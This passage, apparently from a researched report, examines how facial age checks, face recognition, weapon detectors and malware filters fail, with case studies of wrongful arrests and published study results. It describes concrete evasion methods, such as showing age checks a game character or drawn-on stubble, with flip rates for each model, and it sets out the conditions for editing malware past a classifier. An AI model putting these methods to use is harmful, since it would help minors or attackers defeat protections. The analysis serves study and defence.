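Prosecutors' figures have similar limits. Yuan reports that Hongkou prosecutors charged 80 people in 38 cases of infringing personal information between 2019 and the autumn of 2021. The prosecutors described defeating face recognition as a new type of this offense, but the offense also covers ordinary sales of stolen data, so the number of people charged who had faked faces must be below 80.

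INTERPOL (2026) estimates that fraud enhanced by AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but this figure covers all kinds of financial fraud and does not measure how often anyone passes a selfie check. Vixio's *Interpol Highlights AI Fraud Threat as Regulators Focus on Legitimate Use* reports that, according to the same assessment, criminals can buy "synthetic identity kits" that include biometric data, and current tools can copy a face from a few seconds of video. These findings do not show how many buyers succeed.

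Companies that sell identity checks publish much more precise numbers, but they have an interest in making the threat look large. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, repeats figures from one of these companies, Shufti. In 2025, live video deepfakes made up 28.1% of the deepfake fraud that Shufti tracked, face swaps 17.6%, invented faces 42.3% and fake documents 11.9%. Shufti forecast that fake documents would increase by 3,892% in 2026 and invented faces by about 73%. If the other two categories stayed level, fake documents would rise from about an eighth of all the deepfake fraud it tracked to four-fifths within a year.

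Counting the entries in a list of known attacks can also overstate the number of crimes, because some entries describe exercises. SecurityBrief US reports on a later addition to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, in which attackers used open-source tools and publicly available pictures to inject face swaps into remote identity checks. The attackers were employees of iProov, a company that sells face verification, carrying out an exercise.

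Selfie checks at account opening may also address only part of the fraud. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, based on the company's own data from September 2025 to August 2026, reports more fraud against existing accounts than against new ones in banking, payments and professional services. Entrust sells identity checks too, and its customers may not be typical.

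## How have children got past facial age checks?

Children have got past facial age checks by showing the camera photographs of other people and, according to a few accounts, by drawing facial hair on their faces. Adults who tested two of the checks used the face of a video-game character. None of these methods required computing a pattern to fool the classifier or replacing the camera's signal.

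A facial age check is easier to fool with such tricks than a bank's identity check, because it accepts any face that looks old enough and has no ID card or stored face to compare it with.

### From an estimated age to a yes or no

A network estimates an age $f(x)$ from a picture $x$, and the software lets the user in if the estimate reaches the threshold. Some networks output an age directly. Others output a probability for each of several age groups, and the software averages the groups' ages, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the groups are 3–9, 10–19 and 20–29, with midpoints of 6, 14.5 and 24.5, and a child's picture gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The estimated age is

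$$0.50 \times 6 + 0.40 \times 14.5 + 0.10 \times 24.5 = 11.25,$$

so a service with a minimum age of 13 turns the child away. If something on the child's face shifts the probabilities to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, the estimate rises to 13.2 and the child gets in, even though 3–9 is still the most probable group.

Facial age estimates are often off by several years. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven open models on photographs of people whose ages were known. The most accurate model was off by 3.2 years on average, and the least accurate by 9.0.

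An operator can allow for this with a safety margin, which Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, calls a "challenge age". The operator sets the pass mark above the legal age and sends anyone whose estimated age is below it to another check, such as uploading an identity document. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.2 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 years. The table shows what share of users would then pass a check for over-18s, with and without a margin.

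| True age | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

The margin stops nearly all the 16-year-olds, but about nine in ten 20-year-olds have to prove their age in another way. That carries a risk of its own. According to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), attackers in 2025 got hold of identity documents, selfies and other data from roughly 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, by breaking into an outside company's customer support system. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for digital rights and opposes mandatory age checks.)

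A margin above 18 also helps against a weak disguise. If a disguise added three years to every estimate, a 16-year-old's chance of passing would rise from 31% to 60% with a pass mark of 18, but only from 1.2% to 6.7% with a pass mark of 25. The margin doesn't stop someone who shows the camera a 50-year-old's face.

### The face from Death Stranding

On 25 July 2025, UK law began to require effective age checks on services that let users see pornography and certain other harmful material. Discord used a check from the company k-ID, and Reddit used one from Persona. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* (2025) credits X user Dany Sterkhov with publicising a way past Discord's check on the day the law took effect. He had shown the check Sam Porter Bridges, the main character of the video game Death Stranding.

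The video game *Death Stranding* has a photo mode in which players can take a close-up of the main character, Sam Bridges, and adjust his facial expression. For PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*, a member of staff pointed his phone at a screen showing Bridges. When the check asked him to open and close his mouth, he used the game's controls to make Bridges do so. This took about thirty seconds, and the check accepted Bridges even though he was wearing a hat shaped like an otter.

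In *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated*, a report for the technology site The Verge, Warren (2025) got the same result on Discord and then tried Reddit. Reddit's check, run by Persona, required the face to move around rather than open its mouth, so he panned the game's camera around the character until it passed.

The same trick reportedly failed on another provider's check, and PC Gamer warned that other methods might be harder to fool. The magazine also thought the request for movement would stop someone from passing with a printed picture of a game character.

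An age estimate well over 18 was probably reasonable, because Bridges has the face of the actor Norman Reedus and looks middle-aged. The check wrongly accepted his face as a living person's. It is unclear whether a trained network or a fixed rule judged the movement, as with the animated photographs in the Shanghai tax fraud.

The testers were adults, so their success shows that a child could have done the same, but it doesn't show that many did. But the trick needed to work only once per account. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that the number of completed checks on the services it studied peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because many services remember the result of a user's first check. k-ID also said that it does not permanently store the video selfies, which protects honest users but prevents the company from searching old selfies for game characters.

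### What children say they have done

Most of the stories about children and age checks come from *The Online Safety Act* (2026) by Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises families on online safety. The organisation surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025, and held focus groups with 23 children and 21 parents in February 2026.

In the survey, 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to get past and 17% thought they were difficult. Fewer said they had done it themselves. About a third (32%) said they had got around an age restriction in the previous two months, in the following ways:

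| Method | Children who said they had used it |
|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% |
| Someone else's login | 9% |
| Someone else's device | 8% |
| Virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location | 7% |
| Someone else's identity document | 6% |
| A random photo, to pass a facial age check | 3% |

Only the last method is aimed at a face classifier, and about 38 of the children had used it. Just over half had recently been asked to prove their age, and 37% of those reported a facial check, or about 20% of all the children. If all 38 were in this group, roughly one in seven of those who faced a facial check had passed one with someone else's photo.

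The reports of game characters and drawn-on facial hair come from the focus groups, where children described what they had heard about as well as what they had tried. An 11-year-old girl had seen clips online of people using a game character that turned its head. Participants also said that children had drawn on facial hair and that this had worked several times. In the best-known case, a mother said she caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check had verified him as 15. Euronews (2026) and other outlets repeated her story.

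Internet Matters' summary page gives the 32% figure and adds that the methods included "even drawing on facial hair". The survey results contain no figure for that method, so the research doesn't show how many children have tried it.

A later survey suggests that disguises are uncommon. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which BMG Research produced for the UK government, reports a May 2026 survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Of these, 39% said they had at some point got around an age check, mostly by giving a false birth date or ticking a box. Of all the children, 24% said they had posed as someone older, and 6% of that group, or about 1.4% of all the children, said they had used altered images or disguises. Some children may not have admitted everything, and a few may have exaggerated.

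Some children also get past a facial check without trying to fool it. A 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that a check on the gaming platform Roblox had estimated his age as 15, so he was chatting with older children. A girl of the same age said that whenever TikTok detects that she is too young to broadcast live, it bans her for only ten minutes, and then she can start again. If each attempt gives a slightly different estimate, a child near the threshold may get in by repeating the check.

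### Stubble, lipstick and a moustache

Sarridis and colleagues tested drawn-on disguises systematically. They used photographs of children from three public collections, UTKFace, Adience and FairFace. A program located the mouth, eyes and jaw in each photograph, then added beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick as a simple overlay meant to resemble marker pen or ordinary cosmetics. Nothing else in the picture changed, so any difference in the estimated age came from the drawing.

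They used a threshold of 13, the minimum age on many social networks, and measured the flip rate. This is the share of children whom a model correctly judged too young before the change but judged old enough afterwards:

$$\text{flip rate} = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{altered}}) \ge 13 \mid f(x) < 13\bigr).$$

Three of the seven models, FairFace (which shares its name with a collection), MiVOLO and ViT-Age, were networks built to estimate age from pictures. Two more, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, were vision-language models retrained to sort faces into age groups. The last two, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, are general models that answer questions about pictures, and the researchers asked them how old the person appeared to be. The table averages each model's results over the three collections.

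| Model | Average error on unaltered faces | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
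| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All models | 5.1 years | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Stubble worked best overall. It added 2.9 years to the estimated age on average and reversed up to 61% of MiVOLO's correct decisions on one collection of images. In one example, drawn stubble got a 6-year-old past four of the seven models, and red lipstick got the same child past five.

A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of how well it resisted being fooled. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same average error, but stubble flipped 23% of ViT-Age's correct decisions and 3% of LLaVA-1.6's. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.6's training data or design may explain its resistance, but they did not test this. MiVOLO may have been at a disadvantage because it normally uses both the face and the body, and the test gave it only faces.

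The drawn moustache made almost no difference. The models let in about 12% of the children with or without it. It raised a few children's estimated ages above the threshold and lowered about as many below it. MiVOLO's estimates fell by 0.4 years on two of the collections.

These results cast some doubt on the eyebrow pencil story. The boy may have passed with a drawn-on moustache, but an error of three years is ordinary for these models, and the Roblox check apparently estimated that another 12-year-old, who wore no disguise, was 15. Finding out whether the moustache helped would require running the same check on the boy's face without it.

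A more realistic drawing might work better. When Sarridis and colleagues also used an image generator to add realistic versions of the four changes, the average flip rate rose to 36.3% for beards and 15.7% for moustaches, but fell slightly for lipstick. A child's eyebrow-pencil drawing could be closer to either the realistic versions or the earlier ones.

Facial hair depends on age, unlike the misleading cues that networks often learn, such as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray. A network that uses facial hair will usually do better on photographs of people who haven't tried to disguise their age. The cue becomes a weakness only when someone has a reason to fake it by drawing it on.

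The disguises also worked better for some groups of children than for others. On the FairFace collection, stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, but 17.7% for White and 13.9% for East Asian children. Every disguise flipped a larger share of correct decisions for girls than for boys, though the gap ranged from widest for eye makeup (4.8% against 2.4%) to negligible for the moustache (2.0% against 1.9%). A service that relied on such a model would protect some children less well than others, even if its overall error rate looked acceptable.

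### Retraining a small final layer

Sarridis and colleagues then tried to repair the models without fully retraining them. They left each network unchanged and trained a small new classifier on the features the network extracts from a face. This classifier decided only whether somebody was under 13. Children with drawn-on changes made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage training pictures.

At 1%, MiVOLO with ordinary training correctly rejected only 59.2% of the children under whichever of the four changes fooled it most. BPA, a method that sorts the training pictures into clusters of similar ones and adjusts how much each cluster counts, raised this to 93.0%. All seven models reached at least 89% with BPA, and stubble then flipped no more than 5.8% of any model's correct decisions. Evidently, the networks had extracted enough information to tell most of these children from older people, but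 the original final step had used it badly.

The repair looks effective and easy to apply, but the test was less demanding than a real deployment in three ways. The program drew the same kinds of overlay on the training and test pictures, so the new classifier may have learned to spot the overlays rather than to ignore them when judging age. The same thing happened in 2014, when a retrained network learned the style of the fooling images. The children in this test were also aged 3 to 9, well below the threshold. A 12-year-old is harder to classify and more likely to try to get past the check. Finally, the published scores for the repaired models cover only children. A classifier that rejected everyone would score perfectly, so the results don't show how many young men with real beards the new layer would turn away.

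The main experiment also has limits. All the changes were digital, so nobody wore real makeup in front of a phone camera, and the models were open ones rather than the products that Discord or Reddit use. Sarridis and colleagues also point out that a deployed service may combine the face check with other signals, such as an account's activity and contacts, which might expose a child who passed it.

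### What services and regulators have done

Ofcom asked 32 pornography, social media and dating services how they check ages. They had completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, and facial age estimation was the method they offered most often. Most had taken steps to stop users from tricking the checks, including adding liveness checks to the face scan. Some had not followed Ofcom's guidance on liveness checks or on a challenge age. Ofcom contacted these services and urged all operators to examine their suppliers' checks regularly. It did not name the services, so it is not publicly known whether they included those that accepted Sam Porter Bridges's face.

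Ofcom concluded that circumvention appears low, but acknowledged that people may not report it. It assessed only over-18 checks, because the law does not require services to set a minimum age of 13 or to enforce one with a highly effective check. Its assessment therefore does not cover the threshold that Sarridis and colleagues studied.

According to EFF, Discord kept k-ID as its main supplier when it extended its age checks in February 2026, and used Persona for some users in the UK. Discord had also stopped handling identity documents through the customer support system that attackers broke into. It is unclear whether k-ID's check would still accept a game character.

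The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, and expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. It asked Ofcom to report by the end of October 2026 on how services can reliably check whether someone is over 16. A safety margin is harder to use at that age. Assuming the same bell curve of errors as before, a pass mark of 16 would admit 31% of 14-year-olds. Raising the pass mark to 20 would cut this to 7%, but 77% of 17-year-olds, who are old enough to use the service, would have to prove their age another way.

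## What happens when a security system is confidently wrong and nobody attacked it?

When a security system is confidently wrong about someone, staff or police may act on its answer before anybody checks it. In the United States, innocent people have spent months in jail after face recognition searches, and police have pointed guns at a teenager who had been eating crisps. Nobody wore a disguise or tampered with a camera in these cases. Some of the errors were predictable from the number of faces the software had to compare.

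### One face against 10 million

Suppose a camera in the tenant's hallway films a burglar, and the police compare a frame from the video with 10 million driving-licence photographs. The software ranks the photographs by how similar their embeddings are to the burglar's. Its false match rate, the chance that a random stranger scores above the threshold, is one in a million. That is one-hundredth of the maximum NIST allows for services that verify identities.

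If the burglar has never had a licence, all 10 million photographs show other people. The expected number of false matches is $10^7 \times 10^{-6} = 10$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995.$$

The same software is very reliable when it makes only one comparison, as a door lock does:

| Photographs searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
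|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. Real collections also contain twins and lookalikes, and NIST examines their effect on errors separately, according to ID Tech.

The ten strangers would look convincing, because the software picked them out of 10 million people for their resemblance to the burglar. A detective who compares the pictures by eye will probably see the likeness too, and so will a witness.

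Now suppose there is an even chance that the burglar has a licence, and that the software always finds him if he does. An average search then returns 0.5 correct matches and 10 false ones, so about one match in 21 is right. If the detective looks only at the top-ranked photograph, and the burglar always outranks the strangers when he is in the collection, that photograph is right half the time, but only because we assumed an even chance that he has a licence. In a collection he was unlikely to be in, the top photograph would usually show the wrong person.

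A high similarity score, like the door lock's confidence score, is therefore not the probability that the match is right. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores this way and notes that each developer chooses its own scale. Some scores run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000.

The police could raise the threshold, but the software would then miss more of the people it should find. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% in this search, they would need a false match rate of about one in a billion. For investigations after a crime, NIST instead considers it appropriate to use no threshold and have people review the most similar photographs. Such a search always produces candidates, even if the right person isn't in the collection.

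### How accurate is the software?

The best programs rarely miss someone who is in the collection. In a NIST mugshot test with 12 million faces, published in February 2023, software from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% correctly, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. That is about one failure in 830 searches. The software has probably improved since. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, with up to 12 million identities. It also claimed to have cut identification errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

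These hit rates apply only to people whose photographs are in the collection. NIST uses separate searches to measure how often the software returns a stranger when the right person is not in the collection, and calls this the false positive identification rate.

The pictures in the mugshot tests are also unusually good. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A burglar on a hallway camera may be blurred, badly lit and looking at the floor. The picture then shows less of what distinguishes his face, so his own licence photograph may score no higher than those of the ten best-matching strangers.

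Error rates also differ between groups, partly because a system normally applies one threshold to everyone. In one NIST example, a program's false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The collection it searched contained 3.4 times as many East Asian as East European women, which gave the program more chances to confuse them, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Collection size cannot explain the higher rate for West African women, because there were fewer than half as many of them as East European women. NIST cautions that the exact figures apply only to this collection.

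### Detroit and the Williams settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for the theft of watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018. They held him for thirty hours. WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement* reports that the police had compared a grainy surveillance picture with Williams's driving-licence photograph. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match.

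The software gave the police a lead, but they did not find reliable independent evidence that Williams had been in the shop. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the American Civil Liberties Union, summarises the lawsuit the organisation brought for him. His lawyers alleged that the detective left information out of the warrant application and so misled the magistrate into approving the arrest without sufficient grounds. They also alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. The county prosecutor later dismissed the criminal case against Williams.

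Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness's pick from a photo lineup held directly after the search. They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

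The rule about lineups matters because a witness's choice may add very little evidence beyond the match itself. If police put the closest of the ten false matches in a lineup with five people who look less like the burglar, an honest witness may well choose the false match. The police then seem to have two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the same resemblance.

Others were arrested in this way before Williams. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Nijeer Parks, whom police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested in February 2019, and Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested that July. Detroit police later arrested Porcha Woodruff in a carjacking case, and her arrest led to calls in 2023 for the department to stop using face recognition.

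### From a lead to an arrest

In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments it reviewed had arrested suspects based solely on face recognition matches, often against their own policies, according to Best of AI's *Arrested by AI* (2025). In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper identified eight people police had wrongly arrested. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) notes that police had relied on problematic witness statements in six cases, and OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) adds that police had not verified alibis.

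Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin after what the Online News Association's *Arrested by AI* calls a botched investigation. He spent 16 months in jail, longer than anyone else described here.

The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown. An earlier Washington Post investigation obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition, and found that police seldom disclose using it, so many defendants never find out. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quotes Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, who counted at least 16 known cases by September 2026. That is twice the January 2025 count, but some of the new cases are older arrests that only recently became public.

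In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police facial recognition system called FACES included Robert Dillon in a list of possible matches for a man in grainy footage from the restaurant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, while the suspect was allegedly a regular customer. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his lawyers' allegation that the investigating officer treated the possible match as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later, and he sued several Florida police agencies in June 2026.

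Angela Lipps spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home in Tennessee. The thief had used false identity cards. According to Lipps's lawsuit of September 2026, Fargo police ran the photograph from one of these cards through Clearview AI's software, which matched it to Lipps. The police obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested her in July 2025. Prosecutors dismissed all charges on 24 December. Even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the thief.

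Lipps alleges that the detective did not review travel and financial records that placed her in Tennessee, and that he ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the surveillance footage did not have. In March 2026, Fargo's police and city government acknowledged errors in the investigation. By then Lipps had lost her home, her car and her belongings, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

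Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a face recognition search matched him to a suspect in a cheque fraud. The detective apparently did not establish where Osorio had been at the time. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective can still contest the facts, but he does not have automatic immunity at this stage.

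In another case, recorded in the AI Incident Database, the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, agreed to a $200,000 settlement, which was smaller than Detroit's.

### Do people trust a match too much?

Some of these arrests may reflect automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much. The ACLU makes this argument in Dillon's case, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Florida Police Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). Police may see a match as objective or scientific, and once they have a suspect, they may look for evidence that supports the match and overlook evidence that doesn't.

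In September 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The software reportedly gave the match 100 percent certainty. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer phoned his sergeant about the contradiction, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which was far less likely than a wrong match. In January 2026, the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened.

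Police in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo had the same software match for Angela Lipps, which allows a rough comparison. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Trusting the software was therefore not inevitable, and the two departments may have acted differently because of their procedures or their officers.

Lawsuits are a poor way to measure automation bias because they mostly involve people who trusted a wrong match. They leave out officers who rejected a false match and those who trusted a correct one. A proper experiment would show the same pairs of faces to different people, with and without the computer's answer, and compare how often they say the faces match. Some of the computer's answers would need to be wrong, and the participants would ideally be police officers working with realistic deadlines and case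 files.

### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of face recognition say that the software worked as intended in these cases and that the police were at fault. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, a response to the Washington Post's findings, argues that a search is supposed to return people who resemble the suspect, so Dillon's name in a list of possible matches was not an accusation. On this view, police should treat a match like an anonymous tip, as a reason to investigate but never to arrest.

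The arithmetic supports them if the police really do investigate. Suppose that only one in 1,000 licence holders was near the tenant's building on the night of the burglary, and that the police can check this reliably for each match. The expected number of false matches who pass the check falls from 10 to 0.01. If there is still an even chance that the burglar is in the collection, somebody who passes both tests is the burglar about 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a match alone:

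$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.01} \approx 0.98.$$

This works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. Phone records or an alibi would usually qualify, but a lineup based on the search would not.

Rules like this already existed in several of the places where these mistakes happened. According to Osorio's lawsuit, Florence's policy treated a match as only a lead. Lipps's lawyers cite similar policies in West Fargo and at the state level in North Dakota, although a different department, Fargo's, sought her arrest. The Washington Post found that departments often broke their own policies, so a written rule is evidently not enough without training and some consequence for ignoring it.

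The benefits are harder to measure. Court filings by Reno's lawyers suggest that officers considered the casino's system so reliable that they asked for its help identifying suspects, but that is an opinion, not an error rate. Sixteen known wrongful arrests would be few if police had made many thousands of correct identifications. Calculating the share of errors would require a complete count of searches, arrests and outcomes, but police secrecy makes both the successes and the mistakes hard to count.

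### Rite Aid's watchlist

Private companies can act on false matches too, with fewer safeguards than a criminal investigation. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the software matched a customer with someone on its watchlist, employees received an alert on their phones. For most entries, Rite Aid told employees to approach the customer, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

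The watchlist contained tens of thousands of people, and the system in effect checked each customer against all of them. With 20,000 entries and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, about 2% of innocent customers would trigger an alert. A store with 1,000 customers a day would get about 20 false alerts daily, and perhaps no correct ones.

The actual system seems to have been worse. In one five-day period, it generated over 900 alerts for a single picture, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and it produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of the system's total. 99% of those alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Many watchlist pictures were of poor quality, such as screenshots from security cameras, which may have made some of them resemble many customers.

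The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the supplier refused to guarantee it. Rite Aid also failed to track false alerts or to train its staff properly. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front of their families. According to the complaint, this was especially likely to happen to Black, Asian, Latino and female customers.

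The proposed settlement would bar Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its stores or online for five years. It would also require the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

### Alarms about weapons

Weapon detectors have the same difficulty with rare events, since nearly everyone they check is unarmed. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen had been eating crisps and was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, sent an alert about him. The Baltimore Banner reports that police officers pointed their guns at Allen and handcuffed him, but found only the empty crisp bag.

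The human check had in fact worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the picture and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

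The principal had not seen the text message cancelling the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily overlook that message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get such messages and training staff twice a year.

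The cause of the classifier's error is less clear. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object. He found no evidence of racial bias, but Allen's grandfather still believes it played a part.

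The district has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Staff who dismiss hundreds of harmless alerts may become careless with the next one, while someone who rarely sees alerts may take a false one too seriously. Omnilert can also miss real guns, as it did in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to ArcaMax.

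Evolv Technologies' walk-through scanners have both missed weapons and raised false alarms. The company advertised that AI made them more accurate than ordinary metal detectors, and over 800 US schools had them when the FTC took action in November 2024. In October 2022, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If this means that half of all harmless visitors set it off, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning. Elsewhere, scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun and reacted to a lunchbox, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

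The proposed settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. It does not ban the scanners, and many customers have kept them. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah school district called them an "effective deterrent" and said students had brought fewer weapons since their introduction. That is possible even if the scanners miss some weapons, because students may not want to risk being caught. But any drop could also have other causes, and if the district counts only the weapons it finds, missed knives would make the figures look better.

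## Have malware filters, phishing filters and cars been exploited in the same way?

Malware filters face opponents who earn money by getting past them, whereas nearly everyone who walks through a school's weapon scanner is harmless. Researchers have exploited what a commercial malware filter and a commercial spam filter had learned. They have also made stop signs disappear from the display of one production car, although most of their attempts on commercial cars failed. Criminals get malware past filters, but it is rarely possible to tell whether they exploited a learned rule.

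### What a malware filter sees

A filter that checks a program before it runs has to judge it by its file, because the program has not done anything yet. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files for testing malware classifiers. For each Windows program, its software calculates 2,568 numbers, which are the only information the classifier receives. Some describe the whole file, such as its size and how often each byte value occurs. Others record how the file is divided into sections, whether it has a digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 kinds of text that may hint at what the program does.

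The operator wants to know whether the program does harm, but none of the numbers measures that directly. They measure features that correlate with harm in the training files, positively or negatively. For example, large software companies usually sign their programs, but a signature does not make a program harmless.

Someone who alters a photograph to fool a classifier usually wants it to look the same. Someone who alters malware needs it to work the same. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* states this as a formal condition. (*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) deals with Windows programs.) If $\phi$ turns a file $x$ into a list of numbers, $f$ classifies the list and $\delta$ is a series of edits, the attacker needs

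$$f(\phi(x+\delta)) = \text{benign}, \qquad \delta \in S(x), \qquad \text{Sem}(x+\delta) = \text{Sem}(x).$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of edits available for that file, and $\text{Sem}$ stands for what the program does. The simplest form of the gradient sign method is ruled out because changing every byte of a program would almost certainly break it, whereas a photograph stays intact when every pixel changes by 1/255. But the edits can be large, because no person looks at the file.

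According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), the file format of Windows programs has redundancies that let attackers insert, remove or replace content while the program still runs correctly. Every Windows program starts with a small program for DOS, an older operating system, which is there only for compatibility. Joyce and colleagues' software records every entry in the DOS program's header, so a classifier can come to rely on a part of the file that has little to do with what the Windows program does.

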